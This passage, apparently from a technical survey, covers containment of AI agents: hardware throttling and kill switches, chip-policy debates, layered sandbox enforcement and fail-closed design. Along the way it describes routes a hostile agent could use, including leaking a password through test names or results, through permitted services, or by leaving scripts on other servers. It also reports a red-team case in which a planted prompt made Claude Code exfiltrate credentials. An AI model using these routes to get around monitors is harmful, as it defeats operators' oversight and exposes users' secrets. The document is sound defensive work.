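These figures come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre chip, and Ma and Forzani have not built the circuits. After access to the cores' own memory was reduced, the simulated chip's speed settled at its new level within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the shared cache took up to about 80,000 cycles to take full effect, because data already in the closed-off part stayed usable until new data replaced it. Ma and Forzani give this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds.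 Either delay is negligible compared with the time a person needs to decide.

The restrictions were also fairly selective. Six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, mostly lost much less speed than the language models did. One physics simulation was an exception, because it also relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Turning off whole cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

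Combining restrictions gave less predictable results. If two restrictions each halve the speed and act independently, a quarter of the speed should remain. Most pairs left more speed than this kind of calculation predicts, because one bottleneck reduced the effect of the other, but a few left less. For example, shrinking the shared cache forced the chip to use its slower main memory more often, so slowing that memory as well reduced the speed more than it would have with a full-sized cache.

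Throttling can limit the harm while a person investigates. In the earlier example, the agent deleted 3,000 files during the 300 seconds that the decision took. If the model ran at one-fifth of its speed in both phases during that time, and the agent did nothing but wait for the model between deletions, the loss would fall to 600. If the agent spent half its time waiting for tools, each step would take

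0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

times as long, and it would delete 1,000 files. If it had already started a script to do the deleting, throttling the GPU would save nothing.

Ma and Forzani argue that a model could not regain much speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to limited memory. They would count a switch to a smaller model as a success, since it makes the system less capable. That reasoning holds only for tasks that need a strong model, and a smaller one could still delete files or post a password.

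The proposal also doesn't include a way to detect when throttling is needed. The signal to throttle could come from a detector on the chip or from an outside authority, and the chip would have to verify an outside signal before acting on it. When one GPU serves many customers at once, slowing one suspicious agent would probably slow the other customers' work as well, because the circuits act on the chip's memory.

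### Available and proposed mechanisms

Ansari reviewed the literature on hardware controls and sorted 20 mechanisms into four groups by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or as working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to stopping or limiting an AI system.

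| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers suspending accounts or limiting access to chips; export controls |
| Near-term | Limits on the size of computing clusters, set outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Off-switches inside chips; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Network limits inside chips; training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

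Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions and used the more cautious one where sources disagreed. The ratings don't cover throttling because Ma and Forzani published their proposal three months later. By Ansari's definitions, throttling would also require R&D because it exists only in simulation. Guillotine would require R&D too.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The total is five and a half to eight years. Some existing products could shorten the work. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and compares the proposal to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks processor features for a fee.

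Operators can already stop their own systems by simpler means. A cloud provider can suspend an account, a server's management controller can cut the power, and a network card can drop an agent's traffic, as in Sentry's quarantine. Ansari points out that account suspension doesn't affect machines that customers own, and that customers can move to a provider in another country.

### Control over the switch

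The dispute over hardware shutdown is about switches that would let others stop a chip against its owner's wishes. Few people object to an operator having a power switch for its own machines.

Supporters of hardware shutdown want a way to act when owners can't or won't. Petrie mentions stolen chips and the possibility that a laboratory discovers that a common way of training AI produces dangerous systems. Governments might then want to halt such work quickly in many places. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries will need ways to check each other's compliance with any future AI agreement. They found that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of R&D, but that physical inspections can often take their place. The case for a switch inside the chip is weaker where inspectors have access to a site.

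NVIDIA opposes building kill switches into chips. In 2025, after the US lifted restrictions on sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. NVIDIA's chief security officer replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. He distinguished hardware switches from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone.

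The security argument is strong against a secret switch with one key, but weaker against Petrie's proposal, which is public and lets several parties share control of the key. An attacker who stole enough key shares could still unlock chips, and one who destroyed every copy could disable them permanently. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another country can turn off. NVIDIA's own Sentry system can cut off an agent, but the machine's owner controls Sentry.

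Ansari regards politics as the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely. A few countries, especially the United States, would gain power over computers everywhere, and countries that import chips would resist. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might make the idea more acceptable, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

The US Congress is focusing on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act and two other measures on chip exports, but that the Trump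 administration had not endorsed them. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed has since agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

Supporters and critics describe the Chip Security Act's position on kill switches differently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes a clause that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that locks a chip to a region. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether further mechanisms are needed, including a kill switch or reduced performance. These descriptions are compatible, because a law can order a study of a mechanism without requiring its use. They may also refer to different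 drafts.

Location checks can work without any power to stop a chip. The Action Fund describes a method that locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal's trip to the chip and back, and it needs only a software update. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would allow a rule requiring reports to the Commerce Department when a chip's mechanism can't rule out illegal diversion, including when there is evidence of tampering. NVIDIA has announced that specialised cloud companies outside the US must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. These measures would not help anyone stop an agent that misbehaves on a legally owned chip.

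### Completed actions, other machines and safe stops

A shutdown can't undo what an agent has already done. If the publishing script has sent the password to an outside service, the project's owner has to change the password even if the server is turned off.

A shutdown also doesn't stop work on other machines. An agent may have started a program on a rented server, scheduled a task for the next day or passed instructions to another agent. Even within one data centre, the model often runs on different machines from the agent's tools, so stopping the GPUs would leave the publishing script running on its own server.

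Guillotine is designed to limit this spread in advance. A Guillotine machine identifies itself in the certificate it presents when opening an encrypted connection, so that other computers can treat it as suspect. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to prevent models from working together to improve themselves. Neither measure would stop a model from leaving a task running on an ordinary server that accepted it.

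Training can spread across machines too. Ansari cites reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using machines on several continents. If no central operator runs the machines, regulators have no single place to stop the training. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up.

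In some systems, an abrupt stop is dangerous. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its GPUs. A car that loses its driving software on a motorway still has to slow down and pull over. Stopping a coding agent can cause less serious problems, for example if it is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another. Petrie's blocks would work badly in such cases if an allowance ran out unexpectedly, because they make the chip's calculations fail.

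Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Lawmakers have postponed this duty. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

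Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the stop mechanism to be in hardware, and cutting the power would not comply if it left the system in a dangerous condition. The article also puts a person in charge of the stop, so most of the delay will usually be the time that person takes to notice a problem and decide to act. It applies only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include an ordinary coding agent.

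Reaching a safe state usually takes time and depends on working software, which a hostile agent may control. An operator can therefore set a deadline. The stop button first signals the software to finish or reverse its current step, and separate hardware cuts the power after, say, 10 seconds, whether or not the software has responded. In the file-deletion example, an agent that ignored the signal could delete another 100 files in that time. Cars and factory robots can't rely on a power cut alone, so they need an independent controller that can bring them to rest after the AI system has lost power.

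## Combining layers and choosing where each rule is enforced

A stop button that first signals the software and then cuts the power splits one job between two layers. The software has the information needed to stop safely, and the hardware ensures that the system stops even if the software doesn't finish. Layers can also share the work of checking an agent's individual actions. The harness or a gateway sends the lower layers information about which agent is acting, for whom and on what task. The kernel, hypervisor or network card then enforces limits for that task and sends back evidence of what the agent's programs did.

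### The .env rule with shared information

ActPlane stops harmless reports along with harmful ones, and a proxy that examines the report has no record of which files the script opened. An operator could connect the two in a design like this one, which is an illustration and doesn't describe an existing product:

1. The gateway approves the publishing task and gives the kernel check a task number, with the files and addresses that the task needs.
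2. The script reads .env, and the kernel check labels its process.
3. The script contacts the web service through a proxy outside the sandbox. The kernel check sends the proxy the task number and the label.
4. The proxy forwards traffic from unlabelled processes as usual. From a labelled process it accepts only a report in a fixed format, with every test in a set order, each under its name in the approved version of the project, and a single "pass" or "fail" beside it.

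The agent can no longer spell out the password in the test names, because the proxy rejects names that it doesn't recognise. The results themselves still leave a little room. With 42 tests, one report can carry at most 42 bits, apart from anything the agent signals through timing. A random 20-character password made of letters and digits contains

20 × log₂(62) ≈ 119 bits

so a hostile agent that controlled the results would need at least three reports to leak all of it. The price is that error messages no longer appear in the published report, and developers have to read them inside the sandbox.

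### One policy language for two layers

Operators also have to keep the rules at different layers consistent. Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* describes one way to do it. Tigera, which sells software for running agents securely, writes its rules in a policy language called Cedar. The gateway applies these rules directly, and a translator turns some of them into eBPF programs for the kernel. Two such rules, with invented names, could look like this:

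```
permit (principal in Team::"web", action == Action::"callTool",
        resource == Tool::"publish_report")
when { context.hops <= 1 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"openFile", resource)
when { resource.path like "*/.ssh/*" };
```

The first rule lets the web team's agents call a publishing tool if the task has passed through at most one other agent. It stays at the gateway, because the kernel has no record of teams or delegation. The second rule stops every agent from opening the user's login keys. It can be written as a program that runs at an LSM hook.

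Tigera argues that without a common language, an operator ends up with two sets of rules, reviewed by two teams, that diverge over time. This is plausible, although the company offers no measurements. Its published examples evaluate each request separately, so the .env rule would still need labels or some other history. Also, when the kernel refuses an action, the agent receives an ordinary error code. In ActPlane's tests, agents responded much better to explanations, so an operator would benefit from having the gateway send the reason too.

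### OpenShell's supervisor and sandbox

OpenShell, the sandbox in NVIDIA's design with Sentry, divides the work between a trusted program and the kernel. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* lists four parts: sandboxes that hold the agents, a supervisor for each sandbox, a gateway that manages many sandboxes, and a policy prover that checks the rules. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains how they handle a web request:

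1. A program in the sandbox tries to open a connection. The sandbox has no direct route to the network, so the request can go only to the supervisor.
2. Software in the sandbox identifies the program by its path and a hash of its code, and reports this to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor compares the destination, port and program with the operator's rules. It refuses any connection that no rule allows.
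4. The supervisor decrypts the request. If the operator has set rules for this service, it also checks the type of request and the path, for example to allow reading but not deleting.
5. It replaces a placeholder in the request with the real access key and forwards the request.

Meanwhile, Landlock limits which files the agent's programs can open, and seccomp blocks system calls that could help them escape. The software in step 2 is inside the same boundary as the agent, so NVIDIA leaves every decision to the supervisor. But the supervisor relies on evidence from that software, and an agent that took over the sandbox's kernel could presumably falsify it.

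The separation between supervisor and sandbox is recent. As late as May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox. In July, Red Hat (2026), a software company that includes OpenShell in its platform, warned that the supervisor and proxy shared a kernel with the agent, so an attack on that kernel could corrupt the check. NVIDIA's newer documentation describes a supervisor outside the sandbox. With Docker, though, the two communicate through a Unix socket, which normally connects programs on the same kernel, so the weakness probably remains. Running the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel removes that weakness.

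In the running example, OpenShell would keep the web service's access key away from the script. As with Tracekit Box, the script would still need the real database password. A rule could restrict the script to posting to one path of the web service. But rules for ordinary web requests cover only the request type, path and query, so a report containing the password would pass.

Operators also have to turn on blocking. When a request breaks a rule about its type or path, OpenShell by default records the violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to find rules that would interrupt legitimate work, then switching to enforcement.

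### Checking the policy

An operator rarely knows in advance every address an agent will need. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that lets a blocked agent propose a new rule. The refusal lists the destination, the program and the kind of request, and the agent drafts a narrow rule from these details. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox. The agent's explanation accompanies the draft, but only the rule takes effect.

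The policy prover examines such rules before they apply. It uses formal logic to establish that every permission in a policy stays within the operator's limits, or else finds a specific action that exceeds them. Red Hat describes a mode in which OpenShell accepts low-risk proposals without a person if four checks find nothing wrong. They look for a rule that would

- reach the host's internal addresses or a cloud provider's metadata service;
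- open an uninspected connection to a service for which the agent has credentials;
- let a program use credentials at a destination it could not reach before;
- allow a new type of request, such as deletion, where a program already has credentials.

These are sensible checks against misuse of the agent's access keys. But a proof that a policy stays within its limits covers only the limits somebody chose, and none of the four checks, as Red Hat describes them, would catch a rule that opened a public website where the agent has no credentials. An agent could leak a database password through such a site. Red Hat says a "security note" can also prevent automatic approval, which may cover some of these cases.

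Trend Micro, a security company, raised a different objection in March 2026. If OpenShell's rules allowed an agent to contact a billing tool through MCP, OpenShell forwarded the message without inspecting the request inside it. An agent that had received poisoned instructions from another agent could therefore pass them on as approved traffic. NVIDIA has since answered part of this criticism by adding rules for MCP requests in OpenShell 0.0.72, which let the supervisor block a tool's write operation while allowing it to read. But a request to pay an invoice can have the same form whether the user asked for it or an attacker planted it. Distinguishing the two requires a record of where each instruction came from, which the software above OpenShell would have to supply. Trend Micro adds that a false entry in an agent's long-term memory may not influence a decision until a month later.

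### Shared failures

An operator with two layers might estimate their combined miss rate by multiplying. If each misses 1% of violations, and the misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But some failures affect both layers. Let p be each layer's miss rate and β the share of its misses that have a common cause. Then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, which is 11 times the estimate for independent layers. Extending the formula to a third layer shows that adding layers helps little while the common cause remains.

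| Arrangement, each layer missing 1% | Misses per million violations |
|---|---|
| One layer | 10,000 |
| Two layers, independent | 100 |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1,081 |
| Three layers, the same tenth shared by all | 1,001 |
| Two layers, a hundredth of failures shared | 198 |

Adding a third layer prevents 80 misses per million, while reducing the fraction of each layer's misses that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth prevents 883. An operator should therefore look for common causes before adding another layer.

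One common cause is a single policy author. With Tigera's translator, a rule that allows too much at the gateway also allows too much in the kernel. Another is a single vendor, as with NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry. A single credential can also connect layers that look separate, for example when one administrator's password gives access to both the gateway's settings and the monitor's.

Checks that rely on the user's wishes can fail together too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, neither the trained model nor a classifier that compares actions with the user's request had anything unusual to detect. Limits on files and network destinations would have worked regardless of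 who gave the instruction.

A permitted service can defeat several layers at once. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an agent in its Cowork product could send files to an attacker through Anthropic's own web service, which the sandbox had to allow. The company now treats an allowed address as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function the service offers, and it checks whose account a request belongs to as well as where it goes. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* discusses one of the 2026 containment failures at AI laboratories. Those failures also support the view that isolation depends on the security of the services the agent is allowed to reach.

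Average miss rates are also a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

### Whether lower layers are stronger

The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common scale for comparing sandboxes. It has seven layers, numbered from the bottom: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and observability. They are jobs that a sandbox does, so they don't correspond to the processor's privilege levels. Each gets a score for strength, from 0 to 4, and one for granularity (how finely an operator can set the control), from 0 to 3. The full text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives these definitions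 and network examples:

| Strength | Meaning | Network example | Granularity of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network | 0 |
| 1 | Cooperative: the agent's programs can ignore it | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy | 2 |
| 2 | Software-enforced: a separate program enforces it, and an operator can change it | A decrypting proxy that receives all redirected traffic | 3 |
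| 3 | Kernel-enforced: nobody can loosen it during the session | A kernel filter on addresses | 2 |
| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect or attack is absent | No network device | 1 |

Among the examples rated 2 or higher for strength, each stronger one offers coarser control, as the trade-off between tamper resistance and information would predict. Combining layers can avoid this trade-off. For example, when the kernel forces all traffic through a decrypting proxy, the combination scores 3 for both strength and granularity in the taxonomy.

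Scores do not fall steadily from compute isolation to observability, as they would if lower layers were always stronger. The best mechanism scores 4 in each of the first five layers and 3 in each of the top two. Within a layer, the link between lower-level enforcement and a higher score is even weaker. A credential proxy is an ordinary program, but it scores 4 because the secrets never enter the sandbox, while a kernel rule that hides credential files scores 3. A basic container scores only 2, although the kernel enforces it. Some language interpreters that run inside an ordinary process score 4, the same as a Firecracker microVM, even though, according to the taxonomy, a memory error in the interpreter could expose the host.

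These scores are definitions and don't measure how often a mechanism fails. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing. Anthropic has some evidence about failures from its own products, where hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up and the flaws appeared in newer code the company had written around them. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks the older tools have survived, which would be a reason to prefer mature components at any layer.

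"Lower is stronger" is a fair rule for comparing two equally mature checks that do the same job on the same machine. When the checks do different jobs, it matters more whether the agent can reach the check or the secret it protects.

For a combination of products, the taxonomy uses the higher score at each layer. When georgebuilds adds Warden, a tool that governs agents' actions and credentials, to E2B's microVMs, the credential score rises from 1 to 2 and the isolation score stays at 4. Duplicate protections don't raise the score, so this method is more conservative than multiplying miss rates. It can still overrate a poor set-up. If an operator adds a credential proxy but leaves the real keys in the sandbox, the score rises even though the agent can still read the keys.

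### A place for each kind of rule

The table assigns each kind of rule to the layer that has the information needed to apply it and that the agent can't easily bypass.

| Kind of rule | Example | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and style | Explain the reason for a change | Written instructions; no external check on actions can enforce it |
| Identity and delegation | Only finance agents may use the payment tool | Gateway |
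| The user's wishes | Delete records only after the user agrees | Harness or gateway, with a person for serious cases |
| Access to files | Change nothing outside the project | Kernel, or a virtual machine that receives only the project folder |
| Sequences of events | Run the tests before committing; keep .env data off the network | Kernel, with labels or another history |
| Use of secrets | Use this key only for this service | Proxy outside the sandbox that holds the key |
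| Content of requests | Read from this service but never write to it | Decrypting proxy outside the sandbox |
| Destinations | Contact only approved addresses | Host or DPU, with no other route out |
| Separation of customers | One customer's agent can't read another's memory | Hypervisor |
| Proof for an outsider | This published guardrail handled this answer | Trusted execution environment |
| Emergency stop | Halt the agent even if it controls its machine | Management controller or power supply |

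Some rules must be enforced in two places. For example, a ban on deleting customer records needs both a gateway rule for the database tool and a limit on network destinations, so that a script can't reach the database directly.

### When a check fails

Whether an action should go ahead when its check doesn't respond depends on what each choice would cost. Let q be the chance that the unchecked action is harmful, L the damage it would do, and C the cost of making the agent wait. Blocking is the better choice when

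q × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that one unchecked action in 10,000 is harmful and that a delay costs $1. For an edit that takes $50 of work to undo, the expected damage is half a cent, so the agent can continue. For a message that could leak a password and cause $50,000 of damage, the expected damage is $5, so the agent should wait. This calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can make the check fail, because the attacker would crash it just before a harmful action, and the probability that an unchecked action is harmful would rise towards 1. Checks meant to stop attackers should therefore nearly always block actions when they fail.

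OpenShell has moved in this direction. In May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell by default logged a warning and ran the agent without Landlock if the kernel didn't support it. The newer version refuses to start an agent without a basic set of Landlock restrictions. By default it still skips additional file rules that it can't apply, but it raises a high-severity alert.

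### A coding assistant on a laptop

A developer's laptop holds one person's files and passwords, and the likely dangers are honest mistakes by the agent and instructions planted in the text it reads. Apache Magpie gives an example of each: an agent that reads a file of saved logins to spare the user a step, and a bug report containing a request for the contents of a credentials file.

Kernel restrictions are the first layer worth adding, because the operating system already includes the mechanisms. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent write only inside the project and blocks network access by default. It reduced permission prompts by 84%, so users have fewer chances to approve something without reading it. These restrictions have to be in place before the agent loads anything from the project. Three of the flaws that outsiders reported to Anthropic involved code that ran before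 the user had agreed to trust a folder.

A model-based judge is useful as a second check inside the sandbox. Anthropic says its own judge misses about 17% of overeager actions, too many for a judge to replace the sandbox, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. ActPlane's labels are also practical for the .env rule, since they slow a coding task only slightly. Where the tests allow it, using a temporary database with a throwaway password adds even less overhead.

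A virtual machine makes sense if the project contains untrusted code or the user can't evaluate commands. Anthropic chose one for Cowork, which serves office workers. At first, Cowork stopped working altogether when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only the commands inside. Another drawback is that a company's own security software can't inspect programs in the virtual machine. Trusted execution and special network cards add little on a machine that the user controls and can switch off.

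If a restriction on files, destinations or credentials fails to load, the agent should not start. If only the model-based judge stops responding, the agent can keep editing files that the developer can restore, but network requests and deletions outside version control should wait for the user's approval.

### A cloud service with many customers

A cloud provider runs code for customers who don't trust one another, and an attacker can sign up as one. Running each customer's agent in a separate microVM justifies the modest amount of memory it uses. gVisor is a reasonable alternative, and Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs in its chat service. The host also has to cap each sandbox's memory and processor time, because an agent with administrator rights inside the sandbox could remove a cap set there.

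Strong isolation doesn't protect systems outside it, so an agent in a perfect microVM can still delete a remote database if it has a valid password. georgebuilds calls the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and real credentials inside, "a false sense of security". The provider therefore needs a gateway that checks which customer's agent is making each request, and a proxy that holds the credentials. A common language such as Tigera's helps the provider keep rules consistent across many teams and customers. OpenShell can also serve this purpose, but on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, it relies on the cluster's network software to block direct connections. The operator has to confirm that this software enforces the block.

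A DPU is easier to justify in a shared server than in a single user's machine. If one agent took over the host, keys stored there would expose every customer, but a monitor on the DPU, such as Sentry, would still control the traffic that passes through it. A trusted execution environment is worth using when customers don't trust the provider, and proof-of-guardrail could show them which check had run. The provider could no longer inspect those customers' memory, so it would have to rely more on checks at the network boundary.

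Failed checks should block here too, but an outage at a shared gateway would then stop every customer. A gateway that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Two independent copies would reduce this to about 32 seconds. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, such as a bad update that reaches both at once, the yearly downtime is about 53 minutes by the formula for shared misses. The provider should therefore update the copies one at a time. If the policy service goes down, agents already running could continue for a few minutes under the last approved rules, as long as nobody can add permissions until it returns.

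### A laboratory testing a frontier model

Resource-intensive layers are easiest to justify in a laboratory that tests a frontier model. It has to assume that the agent may study the checks and find unreported flaws, and an escape could harm people who never agreed to the test. The laboratory also runs far fewer agents than a cloud provider.

The test should run on dedicated machines, in a virtual machine with no network device. The laboratory can imitate outside services, using invented data and passwords. If the test needs a real service, that service becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the laboratory has to examine it as carefully as the sandbox. The harness should still record the agent's messages and tool calls, because they are the best guide to what the agent was trying to do.

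A second monitor should run on separate hardware, with its own network and administrators. To reduce shared failures, a different team should write its rules and, if possible, a different vendor should supply it. If the laboratory uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), the monitor should run inside it and the agent outside.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes the seven layers of defence that the security company uses when it tests offensive agents. CrowdStrike calls the layers independent, but they could fail together if they shared an administrator's password or a permitted service. The company also reports that no agent has escaped, which is encouraging, though how much this proves depends on how many tests it ran and how capable the agents were.

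Any failed check, including a failure of the log, should stop the test automatically, without waiting for a person to decide. To keep the agent's memory for investigators, as Guillotine's severed level does, the laboratory can pause the virtual machine and disconnect its host from the network. If the pause fails, the management controller can cut the power. After a false alarm, the laboratory has to repeat the test. At least two people should have to agree before any restart.
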